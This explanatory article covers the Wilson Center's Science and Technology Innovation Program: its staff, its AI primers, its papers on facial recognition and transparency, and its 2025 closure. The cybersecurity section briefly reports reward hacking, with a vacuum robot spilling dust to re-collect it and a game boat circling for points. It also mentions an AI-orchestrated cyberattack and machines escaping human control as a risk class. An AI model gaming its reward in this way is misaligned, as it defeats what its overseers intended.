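# The Wilson Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program and its work on AI policy

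## The program, its audiences and its closure

The Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) was the technology policy unit of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington better known as the Wilson Center. From about 2017 until the spring of 2025, it explained artificial intelligence (AI) to people who had to make decisions about it, often without a technical background. Its staff wrote primers, essays and policy papers, taught courses for government employees, testified to Congress and held public events.

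Congress created the Wilson Center in 1968 as the national memorial to President Woodrow Wilson. The center's *Mission and History* calls it a "living memorial". The founding act, in the copy that PolicyRisk hosts, says the center's purpose is to strengthen the relation between scholarship and public affairs. The center belongs to the Smithsonian Institution but has its own board, and it is officially nonpartisan.

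The Wilson Center received an annual appropriation from Congress and had to raise the other 70 percent of its operating budget from individuals, companies and foundations. This private money paid the salaries of more than half the staff, according to the center. It also supported STIP's work: the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for a project on health technology, and Amazon supported one on AI. A recommendation in a STIP paper is the judgment of the one or two people named on it, not the position of the center, which Congress chartered.

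### Machine learning and trustworthy AI

Most of the AI that STIP dealt with was machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions instead of following rules written by hand. A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will default could have a programmer write the rules directly, such as refusing everyone below a certain income. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects records of past loans and their outcomes, then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The programmer then tests the model on loans that weren't used in the fitting, to see whether the pattern holds for them too.

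This method creates two policy problems. If the bank's old loan officers wrongly turned away people from one neighborhood, the records contain few examples of those people repaying, so the model can repeat the mistake. And because the rule is now a large set of numbers instead of a sentence, the bank may be unable to tell a rejected applicant why.

Trustworthy AI is the policy term for AI that meets stated requirements such as safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The requirements need to be stated because nobody can test a loan model, for example, for trustworthiness in general. An auditor can test whether the model refuses creditworthy applicants from two groups at similar rates, once someone has written that down as the requirement. Requirements can also conflict. The auditor's test needs data on which group each applicant belongs to, and a strict privacy rule might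 forbid the bank to collect it.

### The people and the two AI Labs

STIP's AI work began with Eleonore Pauwels, a former European Commission official who had written mainly about genetics. Pauwels spent ten years in the program, according to the Global Center's *Eleonore Pauwels*, and left in 2018, so STIP must date back to at least about 2008. By 2017 Pauwels was running a research project called The AI Lab. Its full name was the Anticipatory Intelligence (AI) Lab, according to FPRI's *Eleonore Pauwels*, a profile from the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a video from November 2017, Pauwels described the lab's mission as developing "an ethos of responsible innovation for AI".

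In practice, the lab's output leaned toward biology. The Wilson Center's *Eleonore Pauwels* lists policy briefs from autumn 2017 on networked biology laboratories, on genome editing combined with AI, and on a race between the United States and China in AI and genomics. Pauwels and S. Denton followed these with a report on AI and privacy in March 2018. STIP also published a general primer on AI in 2017. Pauwels then moved to the United Nations University, where she worked on emerging cybertechnologies, according to Bio Summit's *elly pauwels*. The research lab seems to have ended when she left or soon after, since the later list of initiatives on the Wilson Center website omits it.

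The Wilson Center kept using the name AI Lab for a training course, a free six-week seminar series for congressional and executive branch staff. The course's description, *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, mentions neither Pauwels nor the research project, and compares the course to the center's other training programs, such as a cybersecurity lab for congressional staff. The two AI Labs shared a name and a parent program, but there is no evidence that one grew out of the other. The dates weakly suggest that the course did not grow out of the project. The Wilson Center traced its Technology Labs, the series to which the course belonged, to 2016, a year before the first sign of Pauwels's project. But that series also covered cybersecurity, and the AI course may have joined it later.

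After Pauwels, Anne Bowser and Meg King were the main names on the AI work. The Wilson Center's list of STIP's past AI work dates some of their writing but not their appointments. Bowser argued in August 2020 that banning facial recognition was not enough, and later wrote a paper on transparency. King reported in December 2020 on an event about AI policy in the incoming Congress, wrote about AI and cybersecurity in October 2021, and testified before the House Financial Services Committee. They wrote about matters on which legislators might soon have to vote, and genomics was no longer among their subjects.

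Kellee Wicker was STIP's last director. The Wilson Center's undated announcement of her appointment was made in March 2021 or later, because it quotes Mark Green as the center's president and he took office that month. She came from the NewDEAL, a nonprofit that supports moderate state and local politicians, where she had been chief operating officer. Her degrees were in public policy and Latin American studies. Teaching was a large part of the program by then. The White House Historical Association's *Kellee Wicker* lists games and experiential learning alongside research in describing STIP's work, and the center called the Technology Labs the program's "marquee training offering".

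### Whom the program addressed

STIP presented itself as a bridge between technologists, policymakers, industry and "global stakeholders". The White House Historical Association's profile lists its audiences as Congress, policymakers around the world, and the general public.

STIP did more for policymakers than for its other audiences. It wrote policy papers for them, testified to them and trained their staff. According to the center, more than 1,200 government employees had taken part in the Technology Labs by early 2025. That figure includes the cybersecurity course and does not measure how participants used the training.

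STIP published longer pieces for researchers, including one by John Zysman on the limits and risks of AI, and recruited researchers to teach its seminars. For the public, it produced blog posts and videos and ran the Serious Games Initiative, which used video games to explain science and policy. It also worked with SeedAI, a nonprofit, on events called Hack the Future, which aimed to bring AI education to communities left out of earlier technological change.

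Neither list of audiences includes journalists, but the program plainly courted them. Pauwels wrote for *Scientific American* and *The Diplomat* in the summer of 2017, and STIP's list of past work links to outside coverage of experts warning lawmakers about biased AI. Industry was both an audience and a participant, with employees of Qualcomm and Visa among the fellows on the program's last staff page, the Wilson Center's *Science and Technology Innovation Program*.

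### The closure

In March 2017 President Donald Trump proposed a budget without any public money for the Wilson Center, but the center survived. On 14 March 2025, in his second term, Trump signed an executive order that named it among seven government entities to cut. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, eliminates the parts and functions of these entities that no statute requires, "to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law". It also directs the entities to reduce their required functions, and the staff who perform them, to the legal minimum.

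A president cannot repeal an act of Congress, so the order could not abolish the center itself. Under that legal formula, however, it could remove anything the center did by choice. That included the technology program, which was not part of Congress's request for a memorial that connected scholars with public affairs.

A little over two weeks later, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, arrived at the center. Green resigned on 1 April, voluntarily according to a White House official. News broke on 3 April that about 130 employees had gone on leave and lost access to their email, according to Reuters' *Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center* (2025), which cited the *New York Times*. They would be paid while on leave but could expect to be dismissed soon. A week later, *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent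 DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025), in E&E News, reported that fellows had received termination notices and that the center had canceled its planned events. Five posts remained: a president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. The center told High North News by email that it was complying with the order (*Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order*).

An advanced version of STIP's AI course had begun on 21 March, and four of its six sessions were scheduled for after the staff had gone, the first of them for the next day. Applications were already open for a congressional course in May, and the center had set dates for an executive branch course running into September.

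The White House gave reasons that applied to all seven entities. According to its *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), the order would remove functions that no statute required from "unnecessary governmental entities". Bravender (2025), in *Trump orders cuts to DC think tank*, reported that the order was also part of a drive to "drain the swamp" and end programs that lacked measurable results. Anna Kelly, a deputy press secretary, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Washington did not need another think tank creating "fake jobs for fake 'experts'" at taxpayers' expense.

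Kelly's complaint was about think tanks in general and would apply equally to a good one. The demand for measurable results is a stronger criticism of STIP, whose most prominent statistic was a head count. The appeal to taxpayers is weaker than it sounds, because they covered only about 30 percent of the budget. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had long wanted the appropriation ended, estimated the possible saving at $16 million to $21 million a year. The center was to return its private donations, according to the *New York Times* account in Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*, and it was unclear what would happen to the endowment.

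Supporters were shocked, mostly on behalf of other parts of the center. Bravender reported that energy and environment specialists were dismayed, having regarded the center as a nonpartisan source of talent and ideas. In *USIP, the Wilson Center, and the Politics of Wrecking*, the political scientist Staniland (2025) regretted the loss of many of the country's most publicly engaged analysts of Asia. He also expected the center to end its Cold War history project and to archive or delete its website. In *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center*, the historian Kramer (2025) recalled being "dismayed" by the order. His piece appeared in an issue of the historians' magazine *Passport* that collected tributes to the Cold War project.

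### What remains

The center survived, but Bravender (2025), in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*, judged it "a shell of its former self" by September 2025. Its new president, Natasha Jacome, was describing the past months as a transition. Fellowships came back first, which fits a charter about scholars. David Hale and Philip Reeker, both former diplomats with earlier ties to the center, returned that month as distinguished fellows, according to Bravender (2025), in *Think tank brings back fellows after Trump cuts*. In May 2026 the Wilson Center (2026) announced eleven research fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants. The Wilson Center's *Staff Team* listed nine employees in November 2026, including Jacome, and one consultant, none of them in a technology post.

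The Wilson Center still covers AI, but no longer has a standing program for it with its own director and staff. "Technology and innovation" is one of the four research priorities the center now sets for its fellows, and the description of that priority lists AI first. A Wilson Center listing from October 2026 includes an article by Michael Frank on steps Congress could take on AI safety, and two by Sunny Cheung, one of the eleven research fellows, on robotics and on the chip contest between the United States and China.

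On 10 November 2025 the *New York Times* published "Dismantled by DOGE, a Foreign Policy Center Finds New Life". The article is about the Kennan Institute, the Wilson Center's program on Russia and its neighbors, not the Wilson Center as a whole. The Kennan Institute (2025) shared it as news of its own independence, and the Wilson Center's *A blog of the Kennan Institute* confirms that the institute has become a separate think tank after more than 50 years.

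STIP had no such revival under its own name, but its director and apparently its courses moved to another Washington organization. In October 2025 the Meridian International Center (2025), a nonpartisan diplomacy organization, opened a Center for Technology, Innovation, and Space headed by Wicker. Meridian also offers free "Tech Labs" to government staff, including an AI Lab and an Advanced AI Lab. Meridian's *The Meridian Tech Labs* does not mention the Wilson Center, but it dates the courses to 2016 and repeats some of the old Wilson Center wording almost exactly. It also gives a total of 1,500 alumni, which makes sense only if it includes people who trained at the Wilson Center. Meridian has since added a two-day pilot course for diplomats. There is no sign of a comparable successor to STIP's research papers.

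The papers have fared better than Staniland feared. STIP's page was still online in November 2025, with several staff marked "former". In April 2026 the Wilson Center's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still gave access to 105 items and still listed Wicker as STIP's director, a year after the program had stopped.

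## Primers and essays built on existing research

Much of STIP's writing on AI contained no new data. It combined other people's findings with the writers' own judgment about what might follow for policymakers. The broadest example is *Artificial Intelligence: A Policy-Oriented Introduction*, an 18-page brief for policymakers and research funders that the Wilson Center published in November 2017. Bowser and Pauwels wrote it with Michael Sloan, a research assistant, and Pietro Michelucci, director of the Human Computation Institute. The brief's most distinctive argument came from Michelucci's field, human computation, which involves building systems that give people the parts of a task that software cannot yet do well.

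### The 2017 primer

Bowser and colleagues expected AI to make up for human limits such as boredom and fatigue, to free people from menial work, and to help with problems too complex for anyone to follow unaided, such as directing an emergency response with little information. Their main case study was the driverless car. According to the Wilson Center primer, there were 37,000 transport deaths in the United States in 2015, 95 percent of them on highways. Human factors caused or contributed to 70 percent of fatal single-vehicle crashes and half of those involving several vehicles. These figures set an upper limit on the benefit, because a computer that replaces the driver will make mistakes of its own.

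The primer sorts risks into three classes. Economic risk is mainly the loss of jobs. Risks to safety and agency run from military drones and automated surveillance to machines that escape human control. Social risks come from combining large data sets with automated decisions. For example, software might link a person's name and birth date to a job history and a chronic illness, and a bank or insurer could then turn that person away. The victim would struggle to prove discrimination if the method were a trade secret.

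The evidence is firmest for the social risks, because researchers had already measured some of them. In a 2015 experiment, advertisements for high-paying jobs were more likely to reach men than women. Elsewhere the primer relies heavily on its authors' own work, and 12 of its 44 notes cite work by Pauwels or Michelucci.

Four of the five recommendations are for policymakers and advisory bodies:

- study AI in depth with leading researchers, for instance by working out which jobs are at risk by sector, region and wage level;
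- plan for AI together with other new technologies, and build human participation into it;
- avoid centralizing regulation or dramatically expanding it;
- issue guidance and support communities in which officials and citizens share what they know.

The fifth asks funders to pay for research through both grants and prize competitions.

The Wilson Center primer's advice on regulation has the weakest support. At the time, American agencies regulated AI as part of the products they already oversaw, so the Food and Drug Administration handled precision medicine and the highway safety agency issued guidance on driverless cars. Bowser and colleagues wanted to keep that arrangement because "experts agree" that expanding and centralizing regulation would inhibit growth, but they named no experts. The nearest citation is to a Stanford panel's report, and it instead supports the claim that strong transparency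 requirements can hold firms accountable without stifling innovation. In the same passage, Bowser and colleagues called for safety guidelines, accident investigations and privacy protection, but they didn't settle who would provide these for a product that no agency covers. General-purpose chatbots later made that gap much wider, since one chatbot may give medical, legal and financial advice.

### Human computation

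The argument for human computation is that people are good at making sense of odd situations and computers are good at processing large volumes of data, so a system that combines them should do better than either alone. Nissan planned to combine them in its driverless cars, according to the Wilson Center primer. A car would drive itself until it met a situation it could not navigate, then send its data to a call center, where a person would interpret the scene and guide the car remotely.

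Stall Catchers is an online game that uses the same idea for medical research. Players watch short clips of blood vessels in the brains of mice and mark whether the blood is flowing or has stalled, which saves time for scientists studying Alzheimer's disease. Bowser and colleagues wrote that thousands of players were helping to "accelerate a cure", a generous description, since faster image analysis is a long way from a treatment. The main text also doesn't mention that the game belongs to a project Michelucci launched. Bowser and colleagues give a more modest and more convincing example in stardust@home, where 30,000 volunteers searched a million images and found five particles of interstellar dust.

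These cases show that people and software together could do things that software alone could not. They don't support the primer's larger claim that careful design of such systems will "help ensure that humans remain ultimately in control" as the systems become superhuman. A Stall Catchers player controls one label on one clip, and the scientists decide what to do with it. Nissan's operator has authority over the car, but only after the car's software detects that it needs help. If the software misreads the road and doesn't request help, nobody at the call center knows.

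The arrangement is also unstable. If people do only what software cannot yet do, their share of the work shrinks as the software improves. To keep them in charge, someone has to reserve certain decisions for people even where a machine would be quicker or more accurate. Bowser and colleagues came close to proposing this when they wanted people to drive "societally-relevant decisions", but they didn't explain who would choose which decisions to reserve, or what would stop a company from removing the people to save money.

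### Two disputed sets of figures

On jobs, the Wilson Center primer contrasts an estimate that 47 percent are automatable within a few decades with another that only 6 percent are truly vulnerable. The estimates differ mostly because of their methods. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations in *The Future of Employment* (2013) and found that 47 percent of American employment was in those at high risk. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at individual workers' tasks in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Tasks can vary within an occupation, and a bookkeeper who mostly deals with clients is harder to replace than one who doesn't.

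Bowser and colleagues explained this difference correctly but got the lower number wrong. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated 9 percent for both the United States and the average across 21 countries; their figure of 6 percent was for South Korea. The two studies still disagree after this correction. Both estimated what machines could technically do, not how many people employers would dismiss.

The primer also reports that 52 percent of scientists expected superintelligence to be good for humanity and 31 percent expected it to be bad. These figures come from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but they are average probabilities, not shares of scientists. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100 percent of probability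 among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

The primer describes a minority of scientists as pessimists. In the survey, respondents on average put the chance of a bad outcome at nearly one in three, and more than half of that was for an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. The difference matters to a reader deciding how much to worry. Bowser and colleagues also used the figures as evidence that scientists thought the benefits of continuing AI research outweighed the risks, but Müller and Bostrom had not asked respondents that question.

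### The forecasts

The Wilson Center primer predicts large changes over the next few decades, but "perhaps" more incremental ones than people feared or imagined. It also states that the recent interest in AI did not seem to coincide with fundamental advances. That was already wrong, because five months earlier researchers at Google had published the transformer, the neural network design on which later chatbots were built. ChatGPT followed in 2022. By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, and general-purpose models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Technical progress has not been incremental, even if the wider economy has changed more slowly.

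A less prominent prediction has proved more accurate. Bowser and colleagues suggested that AI might replace routine but high-level mental work before low-skilled jobs that need manual dexterity.

The primer also said that fully machine-based driving could take decades, while systems with human helpers were achievable soon. Whether that was right depends on what counts as fully machine-based. Driverless taxis came much sooner than the primer suggested. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years after the primer, and has since expanded to cities including San Francisco and Los Angeles. But its cars can consult remote staff when they can't interpret a scene, which is roughly the arrangement the primer recommended.

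### Governing narrow AI

Three years after the primer, STIP published *Governing AI*, a longer and more skeptical paper for policymakers by two Berkeley researchers, the political scientist John Zysman and Mark Nitzberg, who ran a center on AI safety. Zysman and Nitzberg (2020) argued that policymakers misunderstood the technology. Because machine learning was a form of statistical inference, it worked poorly on data unlike its training data. It could not reason about cause and effect, understand emotion or judge what an event meant in the wider world. They concluded that governments should set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning software with human-level ability in every area, and govern the narrow tools that companies were selling.

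Zysman and Nitzberg also considered what a government should regulate. Inspecting algorithms, they argued, would require rare skills and provoke endless lawsuits over trade secrets, and with deep learning even an expert might be unable to explain a given result. Rules for AI as such would be too abstract, because an error that is a nuisance in a shirt advertisement can kill in a medical diagnosis. They preferred to set most rules sector by sector, with some general principles across them. They also wanted to regulate the big digital platforms that collect the data and deploy the tools, and compared regulating AI alone to making rules for steam engines when factories first appeared.

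One paper argues that turning a goal such as fairness into a testable requirement is a political task. Its example is an engineer running for mayor of Grenoble who believed there was a single best way to collect garbage. Before anyone can optimize the routes, the city has to decide whether every neighborhood deserves the same service. Using an AI system to plan the routes "efficiently" may settle that question without a debate.

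The paper is a conceptual argument supported by other people's research, and its technical half is badly out of date. Zysman and Nitzberg wrote that an AI system "could never build a rocket after analyzing a book on rocketry" and lacked the common sense of a toddler or a house pet. They conceded in a note that general AI might eventually arrive, but called it fanciful to legislate for something that did not exist. Today one model can write software, interpret a photograph and prove new theorems, so the distinction between narrow and general tools is no longer of much use to legislators.

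The case for regulating uses of AI doesn't depend on that line and has held up better. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. But after ChatGPT's release, European lawmakers added separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which a purely sectoral approach would not have included.

### China and the genome

STIP's essays on security and geopolitics made narrower claims, usually about a rival or an ally. The first came out in February 2017. Pauwels and Vidyarthi (2017), in *Who Will Own The Secrets In Our Genes?*, warned Congress and the new Trump administration that China could overtake the United States in precision medicine, which fits treatments to a patient's genes and circumstances. Machine learning needs very large sets of genetic and health data to connect genes with disease, and Chinese firms were acquiring such data at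 home and in the United States. The company iCarbonX had just invested $100 million in PatientsLikeMe, a Massachusetts network whose members shared details of their chronic illnesses. Pauwels repeated the warning that August in an interview with *The Diplomat*, published as *The Great US-China Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence Race* (Kuo, 2017).

The brief's headline comparison exaggerates China's lead in spending. It compares a Chinese program of $9 billion over 15 years with the American program's initial $215 million, a ratio of about 42 to 1. According to Axios' *How China is pulling ahead on AI and biotech* (2018), the American program had $1.5 billion over ten years, so China was spending about four times as much a year. The brief's map of the industry also shows how far ahead American companies were, with Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, worth $20 billion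 and China's iCarbonX worth $1 billion.

Pauwels and Vidyarthi asked Congress to commission a study of cybersecurity in genomics and suggested encryption standards for genetic data. They also urged the White House to avoid a technological cold war and seek joint research that would benefit both countries. The U.S. government acted more readily on the security concerns than on the call for cooperation, and in 2019 it forced iCarbonX to give up its stake in PatientsLikeMe. The brief also raised concerns about biological defense, but Stanford Law School's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies* describes American worries about genomic data as mainly economic, with genetic weapons a distant prospect at best.

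### Attackers and defenders

*Cybersecurity and AI*, King's October 2021 essay for the Wilson Center, is a short guide for policymakers to the overlap between AI and hacking. It separates three concerns. Attackers can hack an AI system itself, for instance by tampering with the data it learns from. Governments can steal data to build better AI. And AI can help both sides in ordinary hacking, since a tool that finds flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for intruders.

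The evidence varies in quality. King's examples of hacking AI were a robot vacuum cleaner that spat out dust in order to collect it again and a racing boat in a video game that circled for points. Nobody had attacked either system. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which software exploits a badly chosen goal, and they show that AI can fail without an attacker. For data theft, King cited the Chinese-sponsored breach of Microsoft Exchange email servers, which affected between 30,000 and 60,000 organizations. The scale of the breach is clear, but its link to AI rests on an NPR report that gathering data for Chinese AI may have been part of the motive.

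King concluded in 2021 that "the jury is still out" on whether AI would favor attackers or defenders. This was more cautious than the headline of King and Rosen (2019), *AI raises the risk of cyberattack*, which called more AI the best defense. The caution was sensible, as Lohn (2025) was still weighing arguments on both sides in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

King was right to expect automation at every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to moving through its network. In 2019, King and Rosen wrote that people ran most cyberattacks and that these attacks unfolded at human speed. But in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic identified an AI-orchestrated attack, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026).

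### Allies in the Indo-Pacific

The Wilson Center published "Why Artificial Intelligence Matters in the Indo-Pacific" on 14 September 2021, the day STIP and the center's Indo-Pacific Program held an event on AI and American allies in the region. The occasion was the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission wanted a partnership joining NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence allies and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) around common AI standards, according to The Diplomat's *Is an Alliance of Alliances Around AI Feasible?* (2021).

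The event's premise was that the United States could not build AI systems alone. Yll Bajraktari, who had led the commission's staff, divided AI into six components, including hardware, data and talent, and said the commission believed America was ahead in three. He proposed a technology coalition of perhaps 12 or 15 countries. Abraham Denmark, a former Pentagon official for East Asia, was more cautious in the Wilson Center's *AI and Allies in the Indo-Pacific*. Asia has no equivalent of NATO, and every extra member makes agreement harder, so Denmark favored starting with a small core drawn from Japan, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and India.

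This was expert judgment for defense policymakers. The smaller model gained support the next day, when the United States, Britain and Australia announced AUKUS, a three-country security pact that included work on AI. A wider bloc looks harder to build. *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (Nachiappan, 2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries are developing their own approaches and worry about technological dependence.

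### The Global South

STIP's last large theme was AI in poorer and middle-income countries. A series of posts in 2024 opened with an essay for American readers, *The Rise of AI in the Global South*. It argues that Americans benefit when other countries build AI, because people solve the problems they can see. MinoHealth AI Labs built software to diagnose 14 chest conditions in Ghana, which, like the rest of Africa, has few radiologists. Indian startups were making chatbots for speakers of languages that English-centered systems served badly. On security, the essay adds that China was courting these countries on AI while the United States had no systematic approach, much as Huawei had won telecom markets before Washington reacted.

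The success stories are selected examples, so they cannot show how common such successes are. Other posts looked at single countries or regions. One described how Mexico's national AI strategy had stalled, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* identified infrastructure and governance as the main obstacles to the African Union's plans.

Wicker (2024), in *Developing AI Ecosystems in the Global South*, drew on a private discussion in New York that September. The participants came from 12 countries of the Global South, two government agencies from richer countries and three AI companies. Every participant named brain drain as the chief concern. One described students who work for good grades to win a scholarship and leave. Unreliable electricity, scarce computing power and weak ties between universities, companies and governments made it harder to persuade them to stay. The group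 was small and invited, and its members spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check who said what. Wicker presented the findings as a starting point for research in particular countries.

Wicker recommended that governments in the Global South invest in AI talent and hire some of it themselves, that richer governments treat these countries as partners instead of recipients of aid, and that companies create lasting jobs there. The most specific recommendation was that rich countries keep powerful open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, freely available. Wicker argued that restrictions would barely hurt China, which had strong models of its own, but would push developers elsewhere toward suppliers with less regard for democratic values.

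That shift began without any restrictions. In January 2025, a month after the paper came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model, and by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese. Wicker has continued to make the case at Meridian International Center, in *Betting on Billions of Builders*. In May 2026 the center held a roundtable on Latin America, the second in a series on AI in the Global South, according to its *AI Horizons* (2026).

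## Policy papers and company interviews on facial recognition and transparency

Between September 2020 and November 2021, STIP studied facial recognition more closely than it had studied any other use of AI. Bowser led three papers on facial recognition and AI transparency, two of them for a research program called Beyond Bans. According to the Wilson Center's *Announcing Beyond Bans*, the program began because STIP covered bias in its courses for government staff but had no practical guidelines to give them, as nobody had written any.

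### How face matching works

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. One-to-one matching compares a new image with the stored image of one person to verify a claimed identity. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it with their face. One-to-many matching compares the new image with a whole database to identify someone, as when police search mugshots for a face from a body camera.

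The software declares a match when the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match declared between two different people, and a false negative is a true match that the software misses. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so the operator has to decide which error is worse. On a phone, a false negative means the owner has to try again, while a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive can lead police to suspect someone who was not at the scene.

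The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers three times in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief holding a stolen phone has almost no chance of unlocking it, but police who search 1.6 million mugshots for one face should expect about 48 false matches.

### Why a ban was not enough

In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial analysis software, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft announced limits of its own. All three asked for new policy. In *Beyond Bans*, Bowser (2020) agreed that the country needed rules but argued that banning police use would leave most of the problem unsolved. For instance, parole decisions rely on software that predicts reoffending from records of a justice system that imprisons Black people at much higher rates,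 and a ban on face matching would not change that. A ban on police use also would not protect privacy outside policing. Facebook, for example, had just settled a case over its use of facial recognition in Illinois for $550 million.

Bowser's evidence of bias in facial recognition came mainly from two studies, and she misdescribed the first. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Bowser presented these as error rates for facial recognition, but the programs only labeled each face male or female. They didn't compare faces with one another, so the 34.7 percent figure doesn't measure how often police software picks out the wrong person.

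The second study does support her. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 face-matching algorithms on 18 million photographs for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the higher-quality photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Bowser summarized this as a higher risk for "darker-skinned individuals", but NIST had grouped people by race or country of birth and had not examined skin tone.

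Nine months before Bowser's paper, Grother and colleagues had also warned that people were citing studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. Bowser's conclusion holds despite this mistake. In one-to-many searches, false positives were more frequent for African American women, according to the NIST summary reproduced in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. NIST could detect no difference in one-to-many algorithms from a few developers, so the gap isn't inevitable. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, still reports false positives that vary by group even in good photographs, and warns that one-to-many searches can magnify the effect.

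### From principles to requirements

Bowser wanted a national AI strategy with an ethical framework that would become more concrete in four steps. Principles would state the aim, and definitions would say what the principles' terms mean. Standards would then set out how to measure whether a system meets the definitions, and requirements would bind the people who build, buy or use it.

Her example of a requirement was a police body-camera system that does not display matches below a certain confidence threshold. She didn't trace it back through the earlier steps, but it can show how they fit together. The principle could be one the United States has endorsed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: AI should help to ensure "a fair and just society". A definition has to make fairness something an auditor can measure, perhaps that innocent people from every group run about the same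 risk of a false match. A standard then specifies the test, including the kind of camera, the lighting and the number of people from each group. An agency can then require that officers see only matches with scores high enough to keep false positives under an agreed limit for the worst-affected group.

Without the earlier steps, the requirement would be close to meaningless, because each vendor uses its own scale for similarity scores and a threshold that is strict for one product may be lax for another. *Why Banning Facial Recognition is Not Enough*, the Wilson Center's shorter version of the argument, would bar the system from displaying matches "beyond a certain threshold", which, read literally, would hide the best matches.

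The requirement would also change police practice more than Bowser indicated. According to Grother and colleagues, investigators commonly use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human reviewer chooses among them. Bowser proposed human review as another possible requirement, but Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, so human review is a weaker safeguard than the phrase "human in the loop" implies.

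Bowser left open how large a difference between groups is tolerable. According to the NIST study, nobody had formally specified this for any biometric system. She called for "a strong federal authority" on AI to coordinate the work. Three years earlier, she had co-written a primer that advised against centralized regulation.

### The case for bans

Someone who wants a ban can accept nearly all of this. The American Civil Liberties Union filed two wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, over incorrect matches, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). Better software might have prevented those arrests, but it would also make it easier to track people through public places, so no accuracy standard can resolve the privacy objection. Bowser herself wrote that all uses of facial recognition raise privacy concerns. Standards also take years to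 write, and the police are already running searches.

STIP argued that bans are too narrow and give up real benefits. Bowser's best example of a benefit was a campaign in which Delhi police used one-to-many matching to reunite more than 1,500 missing children with their families in under a month. A ban's narrowness makes it insufficient, but not unwise, because a city can forbid its police to use face matching and still reform parole decisions and protect personal data. The shorter version also argues against a moratorium on "research and development efforts", but the local laws Bowser cited restricted use by the police and other agencies.

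The choice between bans and rules has since become less stark. Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) reports that in September 2026 members of Congress revived a bill to halt federal use of biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorized it, so the ban would last only until Congress wrote the rules. Britain has chosen the approach that Bowser preferred. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced legal safeguards and an independent watchdog, while police continue to use the technology.

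### Five kinds of transparency

Transparency appears in almost every list of AI principles, usually without a definition. Bowser, Carmona and Fordyce (2021), in *Unpacking Transparency to Support Ethical AI*, divided it into five strategies for policymakers and developers:

- Disclosure and consent means telling people that an automated system is assessing them and asking whether they agree. Nobody can object to a system they don't know about. But notice isn't consent, and it can come late. The FBI began using facial recognition in 2011, yet the Justice Department published no notice about it until 2016, on the theory that a 1999 notice about fingerprints covered it.
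- Risk management means identifying likely harms, ideally before a system goes into use, when changing or dropping it is still cheap. Its weakness is enforcement, because an agency can ignore a voluntary assessment.
- Openness means publishing data, code or the development history so that outsiders can look for faults. Companies often treat these as trade secrets, and publication can do harm of its own. IBM released a collection of face photographs to help developers reduce bias and then faced a class action over privacy.
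- Explainability means giving a reason for a particular result, which helps the person affected to contest it. Deep learning makes such reasons hard to give, as Zysman and Nitzberg had also pointed out.
- Evaluation and testing measures how a system performs and doesn't require access to its code. NIST's tests let a buyer compare products on the same photographs. Most testing is voluntary, however, and developers have to repeat it as the software changes.

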